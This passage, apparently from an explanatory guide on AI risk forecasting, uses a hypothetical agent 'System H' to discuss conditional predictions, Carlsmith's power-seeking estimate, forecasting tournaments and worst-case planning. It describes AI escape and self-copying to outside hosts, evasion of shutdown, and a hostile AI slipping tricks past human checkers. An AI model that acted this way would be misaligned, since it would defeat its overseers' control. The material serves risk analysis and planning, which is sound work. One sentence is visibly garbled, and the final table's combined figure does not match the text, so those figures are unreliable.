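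Scenarios are if-then predictions. One of the paper's examples is that if someone builds a human-level AI that is easy to copy and cheap to run, it will cause mass unemployment. Nobody can test a scenario directly until its condition holds, so critics have to examine its assumptions one at a time.

Plans are also conditional, but the condition is that someone carries them out, so people can test a plan by trying it. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, predicted a significant advance on problems such as machine use of language if a carefully selected group of scientists worked together for a summer. Scientists met that summer and fell well short of what was hoped, but "significant advance" is vague enough that a loyal participant could still claim success.

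The paper calls the remaining kind "issues and metastatements", meaning claims about AI or AI research in general. One example is the claim that AI systems of almost any design will develop certain dangerous drives. A single harmless system would not refute this claim, so testers would need to examine many designs.

People who discuss H often mix these kinds of statements. "H will exist by 2029" is a timeline, "cutting off the hosts will stop it" is a plan, and "any agent that capable would resist shutdown" is a metastatement. A scenario can depend on an unstated metastatement. If the finished sentence depended on H resisting removal, the general claim about resistance would belong on the list of assumptions, where a critic could challenge it.

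The 2014 paper also shows how much wording matters. Volunteers graded predictions that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had made in 1999 about the world of 2009. They rated fewer than half as true or weakly true and marked some "cannot decide", even though 2009 had passed.

### Nordmann's objection

Even a carefully worded prediction can mislead if people forget the "if". The best-known criticism of this habit comes from Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher at Darmstadt, was writing about ethicists who debated immortality, thought-reading machines and other hoped-for products of nanotechnology, which is engineering at roughly the scale of molecules. He called their work speculative ethics. His argument, using his own example of life extension, goes roughly as follows:

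1. A writer introduces a technology as a possibility: "if we could conquer ageing".
2. The writer draws a consequence: "then we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder".
3. The consequence turns into a demand on people today: anyone who doubts that research can conquer ageing is complicit in murder.
4. The demand has force only if the technology has a real prospect of arriving in some relevant period, and the writer has not shown that it does.
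5. The condition has therefore dropped out of the argument, and people are responding to an imagined future as though it were upon them.

Nordmann accepts the first two steps, calling the full conditional "true and perfectly legitimate", and objects from the third onward. He does not attribute the final accusation of murder to anyone in particular, so the example may be something of a caricature, but the pattern is easy to recognise. He also gives the example of the argument that if machines gain ever greater agency, we need to adjust our criminal codes to hold them responsible.

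Nordmann also describes how writers make the "if" seem settled, for example by extending a trend. The draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces reported that patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 a few years later, and suggested that at a similar rate of progress they might approach the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann doubted that any existing trend led from operating a spelling device to communicating thoughts. In 2023 two American teams reported brain implants that let paralysed people communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation. The workshop's guess was too early but not absurd. Nordmann's distinction still holds, because the implants decoded attempts to speak, not thoughts.

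Another way is to shift the burden of proof. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rests on a big assumption that could be false, so it is important to consider the alternative. Nordmann read him as inferring from this uncertainty that the two outcomes were equally probable. That seems unfair to Bostrom, who had concluded only that people should consider the possibility. It would have been a mistake to infer that human-level AI was coming, or that anyone had to act on it in 2007.

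Nordmann also argues that ethical concern is scarce and that speculation wastes it. He and Arie Rip, who studies science and technology policy, give an example in *Mind the gap revisited* (2009). Ethicists were discussing the privacy of thoughts that no machine could read, while mostly overlooking deep-brain stimulation, an existing treatment for Parkinson's disease that can also alter a patient's mood and even personality.

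Nordmann contrasts this with global warming. When people hear that part of the Netherlands will be under water if present trends continue, they ask whether the trends will continue and whether anyone can stop them, rather than working out an ethics for life under water. An analyst can do the same by adding to each prediction a line on the present conditions that make its "if" clause more or less likely. For H, the analyst might note who can copy the weights out of the developer's network today.

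### Roache's and Grunwald's replies

Rebecca Roache, a British philosopher, argued in a 2008 reply to Nordmann that banning speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important work in ethics. She thought speculation was a red herring and that people should focus on whatever would do most to promote what is valuable. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis shows that a sufficiently severe outcome can merit preparation even if it is highly unlikely.

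Suppose an escape of H would cost £500 million, the chance of one is 1 in 100, and a £200,000 plan would cut the loss by a tenth. The plan's expected benefit is 0.01 × 0.1 × £500 million = £500,000. That is more than the plan costs, so it is worth funding even though an escape probably won't happen.

Nordmann and Rip answered the argument for being prepared by pointing to opportunity costs. If the same £200,000 spent on defending against ordinary computer break-ins would prevent £1 million of losses, the developer should spend it there first. They are right, but this is a reason to compare the two uses of the money, as Roache's approach already requires, not to ignore the unlikely case. The conflict is also milder for H than it was for thought-reading machines, because fast removal from many hosts is useful against ordinary intruders too.

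A weakness of Roache's argument is that if severity can make up for low probability, a writer can justify attention to almost anything by imagining a large enough disaster. The calculation above depends on a probability and an estimate of what the plan would achieve, and both numbers are unreliable for H. Roache shows that a low probability is not enough reason to dismiss a scenario, but that is not enough to choose among thousands of unlikely ones.

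Grunwald defends speculative work on different grounds. He calls the charge of wasted effort misleading because imagined technologies affect the present whether or not anyone builds them. One of his examples is the molecular assembler, a machine that would build objects atom by atom. He considers it scientifically discredited, yet it influenced public debate and American research funding. Another is the fast-breeder reactor at Kalkar in Germany, which was meant to provide almost endless nuclear fuel. Its builders spent about seven billion Deutsche Mark on it, but it never produced electricity. Someone who had critically examined the vision of endless fuel would have been studying a problem that already existed.

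Speculation still cannot tell people what to do. Grunwald concludes that it has a place if writers make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on, but he prefers to call it exploratory philosophy and says it cannot count as applied ethics. Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, similarly argues that Nordmann's idea of anticipation is too narrow. Some people study the future to predict it, while others explore alternatives or ask what today's visions reveal about the people who hold them, and Nordmann's objections apply mainly to the first group. Nordmann and his critics disagree less than their exchanges suggest. He allows improbable thought experiments as long as nobody believes them, and he cites earlier work by Grunwald when he proposes assessing the visions that people promote as a remedy.

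Nordmann's point about the missing condition still holds after these replies, because neither Roache nor Grunwald shows that a consequence can support action once the writer has stopped asking about the "if". His charge about wasted attention now looks weaker for AI. In 2007 he described machines of the kind Bostrom had in mind as "incredible", but agents have since broken into other companies' computers. He also proposed that reasonable extrapolations can be recognised by whether they underwrite research that someone is currently funding. Developers now pay for work on agents that run longer with less supervision, so H would pass that test.

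It is harder to say how far speculation should limit advice. An opinion piece on the Oxford Martin School's website argues that examples of idealised technologies can give only theoretical knowledge, and that the more someone has to guess about a technology's features, the more the inquiry should stay theoretical. This is a sound rule for expensive or intrusive measures. If it applied to all advice, an analyst could not recommend that a developer check its emergency phone numbers, which is sensible even if most of the guesses about H are wrong.

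### Common faults in wording

The condition most often disappears in the summary. An analyst writes the finished sentence about H, and a colleague puts this at the top of the page:

> Rogue AI agents will survive shutdown attempts for a week.

Without the "if", this line becomes a forecast, and nobody has offered any evidence for it. Most readers will see only this line, so it has to include the condition. "If 20 copies were running at outside hosts, one would probably last a week" is only slightly longer.

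Some antecedents already contain the harm:

> If an AI agent escapes and defeats every attempt to stop it, people will lose control of it.

This prediction sounds strong because nobody can dispute it, but its second half only repeats the first. A subtler version begins "If a hostile AI agent escapes", where the word "hostile" already assumes a whole threat assessment. The "if" clause should stop at a point where people can still act, and a reader should be able to accept it while denying the "then" clause.

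Other predictions have a consequent that nobody could observe:

> If companies deploy System H widely, human agency will gradually erode.

This may be true, and it may matter more than anything about hosting companies, but the writer has not said what anyone would see if it happened. The writer could instead predict that within a year hospital managers will approve more than half of H's purchases over £10,000 without opening the file. That captures only part of what the writer meant, so it would be wise to make several such predictions.

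The fault that is hardest to notice is an unstated assumption that people will do nothing:

> If each copy of System H makes one new copy a day, there will be over a billion copies in 30 days.

The arithmetic is correct, since 2^30 is 1,073,741,824. But the writer has assumed that for a month no host removes a copy, runs out of machines or checks who is paying. If hosts removed 40% of all copies each day after that day's copying, the number would grow by a factor of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 a day, and one copy would become about 240 in 30 days. If they removed 60%, the factor would be 0.8 and the copies would soon be gone. People may well respond slowly, but the writer should say how slowly and give evidence. "If System H gets out, the developer will just switch it off" also assumes a response without evidence, in this case a quick and competent one.

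## Putting probabilities on if-then predictions and checking them

The finished prediction about System H is that at least one copy will "probably" still be running after seven days. One reader may take "probably" to mean 55% and another 95%. If the analyst writes 90% instead, colleagues know what the claim is, can combine it with other estimates, and can later compare it with events. But people often combine probabilities wrongly, and if-then predictions are hard to check when the condition may never come true.

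### The chain rule

The probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is the share of the cases where A holds in which B holds too:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

This works only if P(A) is above zero. Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives the probability that both happen, and the chain rule extends this to longer sequences:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 0.2 chance that H will exist by 2029, a 0.3 chance that it leaves its developer's control if it exists, and a 0.1 chance that it causes a catastrophe if it gets that far. These numbers are invented. The overall probability is

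0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.006

In 1,000 possible futures, H exists in 200, leaves its developer's control in 60 of those, and causes a catastrophe in 6 of those 60. The probability that H causes a catastrophe is therefore 0.006 overall and 0.1 if it leaves its developer's control, so anyone who quotes one of these figures has to say what it assumes.

Readers lose the condition from a number as easily as from a sentence. In spring 2026 a survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes, asked a panel of experts whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median answer was 80%. The experts were then asked to suppose that this happens and to say when, and the median year was 2050. It is tempting to report that experts think AGI is as likely as not by 2050. But half of 80% is 40%, so the unconditional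 chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40%, and the even-odds date falls somewhere in the late 2050s. (Multiplying medians from a group is only approximate.)

### New evidence

Now suppose the analyst learns that a developer is hiring staff to supervise month-long agents, and judges this news four times as likely in futures where H gets built as in futures where it doesn't. The easiest way to update is with odds. A probability of 0.2 means odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. Multiplying by four gives 4 to 4, which is a probability of 0.5. The total becomes

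0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.015

The other two numbers stay the same only because the hiring news is irrelevant to them. If the analyst had instead learned that the developer failed a security audit, the 0.3 would need to rise, and perhaps the 0.1 as well.

Forecasters can also easily count the same evidence twice. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 0.8, but a second newspaper repeating the first one's story should leave the probability at 0.5.

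### Conditional probabilities and the effects of actions

The probability of a catastrophe given that regulators restrict AI does not measure the effect of restriction. Suppose that AI is liable to cause a catastrophe in 200 of 1,000 possible worlds, the hazardous ones, and that the other 800 are benign and have no catastrophes. Regulators can partly tell which kind of world they are in, so they restrict AI in 80% of the hazardous worlds and 10% of the benign ones. In a hazardous world, restriction cuts the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 10%.

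| | Restricted | Not restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous worlds | 160 worlds, 16 catastrophes | 40 worlds, 8 catastrophes |
| Benign worlds | 80 worlds, no catastrophes | 720 worlds, no catastrophes |
| All worlds | 16 in 240, about 6.7% | 8 in 760, about 1.1% |

Catastrophe is about six times as common where regulators restrict AI, even though restriction halves any danger that exists. This is because regulators mostly restrict AI when they see trouble, so restriction is a sign of a hazardous world.

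To find the effect of restriction, the analyst has to compare the same worlds under both policies. If regulators restricted AI in all 1,000 worlds, there would be 200 × 0.1 = 20 catastrophes, or 2%. If they restricted it in none, there would be 40, or 4%. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the probability under an imposed policy as P(catastrophe | do(restrict)) to distinguish it from the ordinary conditional probability, P(catastrophe | restrict).

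The mistake can also make restrictions look more effective than they are. If only careful developers accepted restrictions, restricted systems would have a good safety record even if the restrictions achieved nothing.

The same problem affects the prediction about H. Suppose that, in the records, incidents end sooner when the developer has a shutdown agreement with its hosts. Developers who sign agreements may also have better security staff, so we can't tell from the records alone how much an agreement would help. A drill could measure this if the organisers chose at random which hosts work under an agreement. Without such a test, anyone who predicts that "if the developer signs agreements, copies will be gone in two days" should explain how the agreement would speed up their removal.

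### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known estimate built on the chain rule is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, broke the worry about AI systems seizing power by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand power | 65% | 65% |
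| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Making them safe in this respect is much harder than making unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of those in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

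He rounded the result to 5% but did not claim much precision for it. When he tried low and high values for each of the six steps, the answer ran from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%, but he gave no new values for the steps, so readers cannot tell which ones he had changed his mind about.

The method has held up better than the number it produced. The objections to the method have also lasted, and Carlsmith raised several of them himself. One is that people struggle to fully imagine that the earlier steps have already happened, so they underestimate how correlated the steps are. The example of H shows how this lowers the result. Suppose half of all developers who might build H are careless. H escapes from a careless developer with probability 0.5 and from a careful one with probability 0.1, for an average of 0.3. An escape leads to a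 catastrophe with probability 0.18 if the developer is careless and 0.02 if it is careful, for an average of 0.1. An analyst who multiplies the averages gets 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. But five out of six escapes would come from careless developers, so the probability of catastrophe given an escape is about 0.153, and the correct product is about 0.046. The analyst's result is about a third too low because it ignores that an escape is evidence that the developer is careless.

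Long chains also tend to produce low totals because people are reluctant to give any step a very high probability. Ten steps at 0.9 each multiply to 0.35, and twenty multiply to 0.12. As a check, Carlsmith rewrote his six-step argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The short version drops the requirement for strong incentives, so it covers every future that the long one covers and some others. Its probability should therefore be at least as high, but it is 4.6%, compared with 5.1% for the long version. The inconsistency is small compared with his other uncertainties, but it shows that a person's estimates can be inconsistent even after some care. He also admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of the six steps, which weakened the check.

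The chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong commercial incentive, or a system less capable than the one in the first step might seek power. Carlsmith therefore called the product of his probabilities a lower bound and suggested adding a percentage point or two. The 0.006 for H also leaves out any catastrophe caused by a weaker agent, or by H acting on a criminal's orders without leaving the developer's computers.

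These objections do not show that a single direct guess would be better, because a guess hides the steps and some outcomes do need many things to go wrong. Carlsmith also had doubts in the other direction, because his argument described "a very specific way things could go" and the people he discussed it with were mostly people who already worried about AI. A chain is most useful for finding out where people disagree. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests borrowing another person's breakdown of a problem and filling in one's own probabilities. Two analysts who do this with H may find that they agree about escapes and disagree only about whether anyone will build it.

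### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute has done much of the research on whether such probabilities can be trusted. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes its largest early study, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months of 2022 forecasting threats to humanity. They deliberated in four stages and had incentives to be accurate and to give reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

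According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. A commenter on the announcement points out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who remained may not have been typical of their fields.

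Thirty-eight of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Across three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems achieved, and experts 24.6%. For gold-medal performance at the Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025, superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

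The four results were not independent, because language models improved faster than people expected and that raised all four scores. It is therefore fairer to count the results as one large surprise than as four, although the superforecasters' probabilities would make the combination a 1-in-32,000 event if the results were independent. The forecasters did overestimate progress in climate technology, expecting cheaper green hydrogen and more carbon capture than the world got by 2024, so they did not underestimate all technology.

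Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, where such rules tend to do well. Even so, an analyst forecasting how fast hosts will respond next year should first write down this year's figure and then explain any departure from it. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, so asking several colleagues is also worthwhile.

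### Why sceptics and worriers did not converge

In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Over eight weeks they read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to the attention AI risk had received after the release of GPT-4, rather than to anything the sceptics had said. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap.

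One of the best cruxes due to resolve by 2030 was close to H: whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. This suggests that a few good tests are unlikely to settle the argument.

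The participants disagreed partly about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave fairly similar chances of some severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. They might find it easier to agree on an if-then prediction, because it doesn't depend on when the condition is met. But they also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements are about what would happen once the condition was met, so they would remain even if everyone accepted the condition.

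Another highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030, since thoughtful people usually change their minds for a reason. The question also shows again why a conditional probability is a poor guide to action, because persuading peers to worry less would not make AI safer.

### Choosing questions that would change a forecast

The institute's conditional trees project tried to find informative questions more systematically. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would noticeably change their estimates of the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100. They turned the responses into 75 questions whose answers could later be checked. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated the probability of each event and how much their extinction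 estimate would change if it did or did not happen.

The researchers ranked the questions by "value of information", which depends on both the size of the change and the chance of it. A simple version is the average change in the forecast. For H, suppose one discovery would raise the forecast from 0.006 to 0.1 but has only a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening. Another has a 40% chance and would raise the forecast to 0.012, while its absence would lower it to 0.002. The average change is about 0.0002 for the first discovery and 0.0048 for the second, so the second is worth more of the analyst's time. Its numbers are also consistent, since 0.4 × 0.012 + 0.6 × 0.002 equals the original 0.006.

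Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites (p = 0.025). This evidence is only preliminary, given the eight forecasters and the slow, expensive procedure. The scores were also low in absolute terms. McCaslin and colleagues express them as a percentage of what a forecaster would learn from being told the final answer. The top question, about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response, scored 6.3%, but it would give little early warning. A question about AI systems being used to freeze people's assets or keep them from voting or travelling scored 3.6%, and one about developers having to spend more than $5 million disabling a power-seeking AI scored 1.6%.

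A website question about restrictions on computing power scored only 0.13%, but the score could be low even if forecasters expected restrictions to reduce the danger. They might also take restrictions as a sign that the danger had grown, and the two effects could largely cancel out.

In a later pilot,  and the institute used test results as the conditions.

In METR (2025), 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would speed up and how society would be affected given each of several hypothetical evaluation results. Making predictions conditional on evaluation results is a good form for predictions about H, because a tester can check whether the condition has come true.

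### Expert underestimation in recent surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters about AI. In late 2025 it asked them to predict the best score AI would achieve on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, and the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five, and that earlier models had already solved three between them.

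The spring 2026 survey points the same way. It asked experts to forecast the longest time horizon, at 80% reliability, that METR would measure by the end of the year, and the median answer was 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. That was still below the median forecast, but close to it with more than seven months of the year left.

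Together with the tournament results, this is a fair reason to raise a cautious expert's probability that H will exist soon, but not to raise the 0.3 or the 0.1. Experts who misjudge how fast programming scores rise may still be right, or wrong in either direction, about how quickly hosting companies remove an intruder.

### Scoring a prediction whose condition never occurs

A common way to score a probability is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If 20 copies of H turn up at outside hosts and one lasts the week, the analyst who said 0.9 scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If the hosts remove them all in time, the score is 0.81.

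If no copies turn up before the end of 2027, the prediction is void and gets no score. Counting it as correct would be a mistake. In elementary logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so an analyst scored by that rule could get a perfect record by making only predictions whose conditions are never met.

Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) shows how long scoring can take. It pairs the question of whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100 with four early indicators. For each indicator, forecasters estimate the probability of that outcome if the indicator event happens and if it doesn't. One of these two forecasts will become void. The other may stay open until 2100, and might never be scored if the population does fall that far.

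Analysts therefore have to score earlier events that bear on the prediction. For H, they might forecast the following:

- In the next drill, the hosts will take more than a week to remove all 20 harmless test programs: 0.7.
- By the end of the year, some agent will install its own weights on a fresh machine in at least 8 of 10 trials: 0.25.

The drill tests the "then" part of the prediction, and the trials test how close the "if" part is. It is best to score the two parts separately, since an analyst may be good at judging hosts and poor at judging AI progress. Suppose the hosts miss the deadline in four out of five drills. An analyst who gave a missed deadline a probability of 0.7 each time has an average score of (4 × 0.09 + 0.49) / 5 = 0.17, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 0.5 (lower is better). Five drills are too few to rule out luck, but H itself has not yet provided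 any cases to score.

A good score on early indicators does not show that a person's views about the distant future are right. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the settled questions and their beliefs about long-term risk. The indicators should therefore be close to the prediction's own assumptions. A drill at the same five hosts gives some evidence of how those hosts would deal with H, while skill at forecasting the price of hydrogen probably gives very little.

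*Improving judgments of existential risk* proposes another method, reciprocal scoring, for questions that nobody can settle in time. Top forecasters predict one another's judgements, and the organisers score them on how accurate those predictions are. This gives forecasters a reason to think carefully and produces a result within weeks. But if the whole group makes the same mistake, the forecasters who match it most closely score best. The experts and superforecasters of 2022, for example, could have scored well by predicting one another's low estimates for the Mathematical Olympiad and still all been wrong.

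### When to give a range or no number

A single probability does not show how much evidence supports it. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates this with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and knows nothing about the other three. They could reasonably estimate the chance of rolling a star as 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has one. But the evidence only establishes that between one and four of the six sides have a star. Lohn calls the lower bound, 1/6, "belief" and the upper bound, 4/6, "plausibility". The gap between them is ignorance, which more evidence could reduce.

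Lohn suggests giving three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. An adviser who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe might mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, claiming to know the odds well, while another might mean 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, having almost no evidence but three times as much against catastrophe as for it. A minister should treat these two advisers differently. However, the three numbers are themselves guesses, and most officials will not know what to do with them. Lohn also suggests a simpler method, which is to say how strong the evidence is for the event and, separately, how strong it is against it, something any analyst can do in two sentences.

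For H, a single number is reasonable where there are records or drills, as with the time hosts take to remove a program. Where informed people disagree, a range is more honest. Suppose their estimates run from 0.05 to 0.5 for H existing, from 0.1 to 0.5 for it then leaving the developer's control, and from 0.01 to 0.3 for a catastrophe after that. Multiplying the low ends gives 0.00005 and multiplying the high ends gives 0.075, 1,500 times as much. Those extremes are unlikely because they require every estimate to be wrong in the same direction, but correlated errors make them more likely than they seem. The analyst should show the range for each step so readers can see which disagreement matters most.

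People can still make a decision when their probability estimates vary widely. The £200,000 plan for H would cut a £500 million loss by a tenth, saving £50 million if H escaped. It therefore pays for itself if the chance of an escape is above 200,000 / 50,000,000 = 0.004, or 1 in 250. The low estimates for the first two steps give 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, which is just above that. Anyone whose estimate falls within the range can therefore support the plan, provided they accept the figures for the loss and the saving.

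Sometimes it is better to give no number. "Human agency will gradually erode" has no agreed outcome, so 30% would mean something different to each reader. A number is also not very useful if it depends mostly on how the question was asked. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement cited a survey in which the public's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people were asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the effect had surprised the staff and was probably weaker among the tournament's participants, but nobody had measured it in them. If an analyst's estimate for H changes greatly when a colleague asks for it as odds, the analyst should leave it out and give the evidence for and against instead. The official can still choose a course of action, since some decision rules don't use probabilities.

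## Choosing and limiting the worst case

Some rules for deciding without probabilities compare options by their worst outcomes. Maximin, for example, picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Using such a rule requires identifying the worst outcome, which is not obvious for System H. H might run up a large hosting bill or close a hospital, and an analyst can always imagine something worse. A worst case is therefore only the most harmful outcome among those the analyst has agreed to consider, and two analysts who consider different outcomes can arrive at different worst cases without either being mistaken.

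### Why assume the worst?

People who work on AI safety often propose assuming that things will go as badly as possible. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (Buck Shlegeris, 2021) argues that they have several different reasons for this and tend to confuse them. Shlegeris wrote the post after noticing that he had confused them himself.

Sometimes an opponent is optimising against you, searching for whatever will defeat you. In Shlegeris's example, an AI with hostile aims proposes actions, and ten clever people check them for hidden tricks. The AI will probably find a trick that they miss, even though only a tiny share of possible actions would be disastrous, because it is looking for exactly those. Human opponents search in the same way. Suppose one hosting company in 10,000 rents out machines without checking who is paying. A faulty script that contacts 100 companies at random has a 1%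 chance of reaching it, but a criminal who searches for lax companies will probably find it.

A bad outcome can also be likely because most of the possibilities are bad, even though nobody is searching for the bad ones. Some researchers argue this about training, because developers adjust a model until it scores well, and most high-scoring models might have the wrong goals. But training isn't aimed at producing a dangerous model, so if half the models it could find were safe, the developer would have about an even chance of getting a safe one. The risk depends on how common the bad results are. Shlegeris had been confusing this situation with facing an opponent, where a single gap can be fatal.

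Cryptographers assume the worst because they want solutions that hold generally. They design codes as though an eavesdropper reads every message, though they know that usually nobody is listening. A code that is secure against an eavesdropper also works without one, but the reverse is not true. Similarly, a shutdown procedure for H that works when the developer's network is down should also work when the network is up.

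Another reason is that effort may count most in bad worlds. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success, P, follows a logistic curve:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(progress − difficulty))

The slope of this curve, P × (1 − P), measures how much a little extra progress helps. It is 0.25 when success and failure are equally likely and 0.0099 when the chance of success is 1% or 99%, so the same work helps about 25 times as much in the evenly balanced case. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance to a world where success is 99% likely and a 10% chance to one where it is 50% likely. Work aimed at the worse world is still worth nearly three times as much as work aimed at the better one, since 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 and 0.9 × 0.0099 = 0.0089.

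This argument does not support working on the worst case, where failure is almost certain and extra work changes little. Someone who expects failure should concentrate on worlds that are better than they expect. The exact figures depend on the assumed curve, but the general point should hold whenever effort achieves little in both hopeless and easy cases.

Finally, the risks from many unlikely failures can add up. For example, a terrorist could get a job labeling an AI system's training data and corrupt the data. Shlegeris considers this unlikely but thinks there are probably 100 other scenarios about as plausible. If 100 such failures were independent and each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%.

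Shlegeris also credits Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, with observing that people are generally too optimistic about their plans. That is a good reason to make an estimate somewhat more pessimistic, but not to assume the worst case.

### Expecting a bad outcome and working on it

One reader complained that the post was a list with no clear thread. Mary Phuong, who discussed it with Shlegeris, provided much of the missing structure by separating the question of when to believe that things will go badly from the question of when to work on the cases where they do.

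You have reason to expect a bad outcome if you face an opponent or if most of the possibilities are bad. Wanting a general solution or hoping to make the most difference is a reason to work on a bad outcome, but not to expect one. The argument from many small failures gives some reason to do both, because it predicts that something will go wrong without predicting any particular failure.

Planners for H need to distinguish assumptions made for planning from claims about how H would behave. To make a plan robust, they can assume that H evades every routine check without claiming that it would. Saying that H would search for gaps in the checks is a claim about its disposition, which needs evidence that nobody has. Planners can avoid this problem by making the opponent a criminal who controls H, since there is plenty of evidence that criminals look for gaps.

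The distinction also affects how to answer someone who calls a scenario far-fetched. The middle column below paraphrases the replies Shlegeris recommends, and the last column gives evidence or arguments that would defeat them.

| Reason for assuming the worst | Reply to "that is far-fetched" | What would defeat the reply |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent is searching for weak points | "It would be odd as an accident, but someone is looking for it." | Evidence that nobody is searching, or that the weak point is absent or too hard to find |
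| Most possibilities are bad | "I disagree. Let's look at how common the bad cases are." | Evidence that they are rare |
| A solution should hold generally | "Perhaps, but a solution to this will work in easier cases too." | Proof that the hard version has no solution, or one that costs far too much |
| Effort counts most in bad worlds | "Yes, it is worse than I expect, but I can make the most difference there." | Evidence that the work would achieve more elsewhere |
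| Many small failures add up | "This one probably won't happen, but it is worth removing along with the others." | A total bill for the fixes that exceeds the harm they prevent |

Changing rows in the middle of an argument is a bad sign. An analyst might begin by saying that H's escape is only a planning assumption, and then, when a manager asks about the cost, reply that H would certainly look for a way out. The manager should ask for evidence of that.

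### Building a worst case for System H

The analyst should first choose one harm and a way to measure it. Otherwise, each time someone shows that one disaster can be contained, the discussion can move to another. For H, a workable measure is the copy-day, which is one copy running for one day beyond its developer's reach. Copy-days do not measure damage directly, but H would need time outside to do damage, and investigators could count copy-days from the hosts' records.

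The next step is to start from an ordinary case and change one assumption at a time. Suppose there are 20 copies, the developer notices them immediately, and the hosts take three days on average to remove each one.

| Change to the ordinary case | Copy-days |
|---|---|
| None | 20 × 3 = 60 |
| Twice as many copies | 40 × 3 = 120 |
| Hosts take twice as long | 20 × 6 = 120 |
| Developer notices eight days late | 20 × (8 + 3) = 220 |
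| All of these together | 40 × (8 + 6) = 560 |

OpenAI took eight days to detect the Hugging Face incident. A delay of that length does much more harm than either of the other changes alone, so the developer should probably spend its money on detection first. The analyst should also try combinations, because the changes add 60, 60 and 160 copy-days separately, a total of 280, but 500 together (last row). The combined case should include only changes that could plausibly coincide. Late detection and slow removal could easily do so, since both are more likely over a public holiday.

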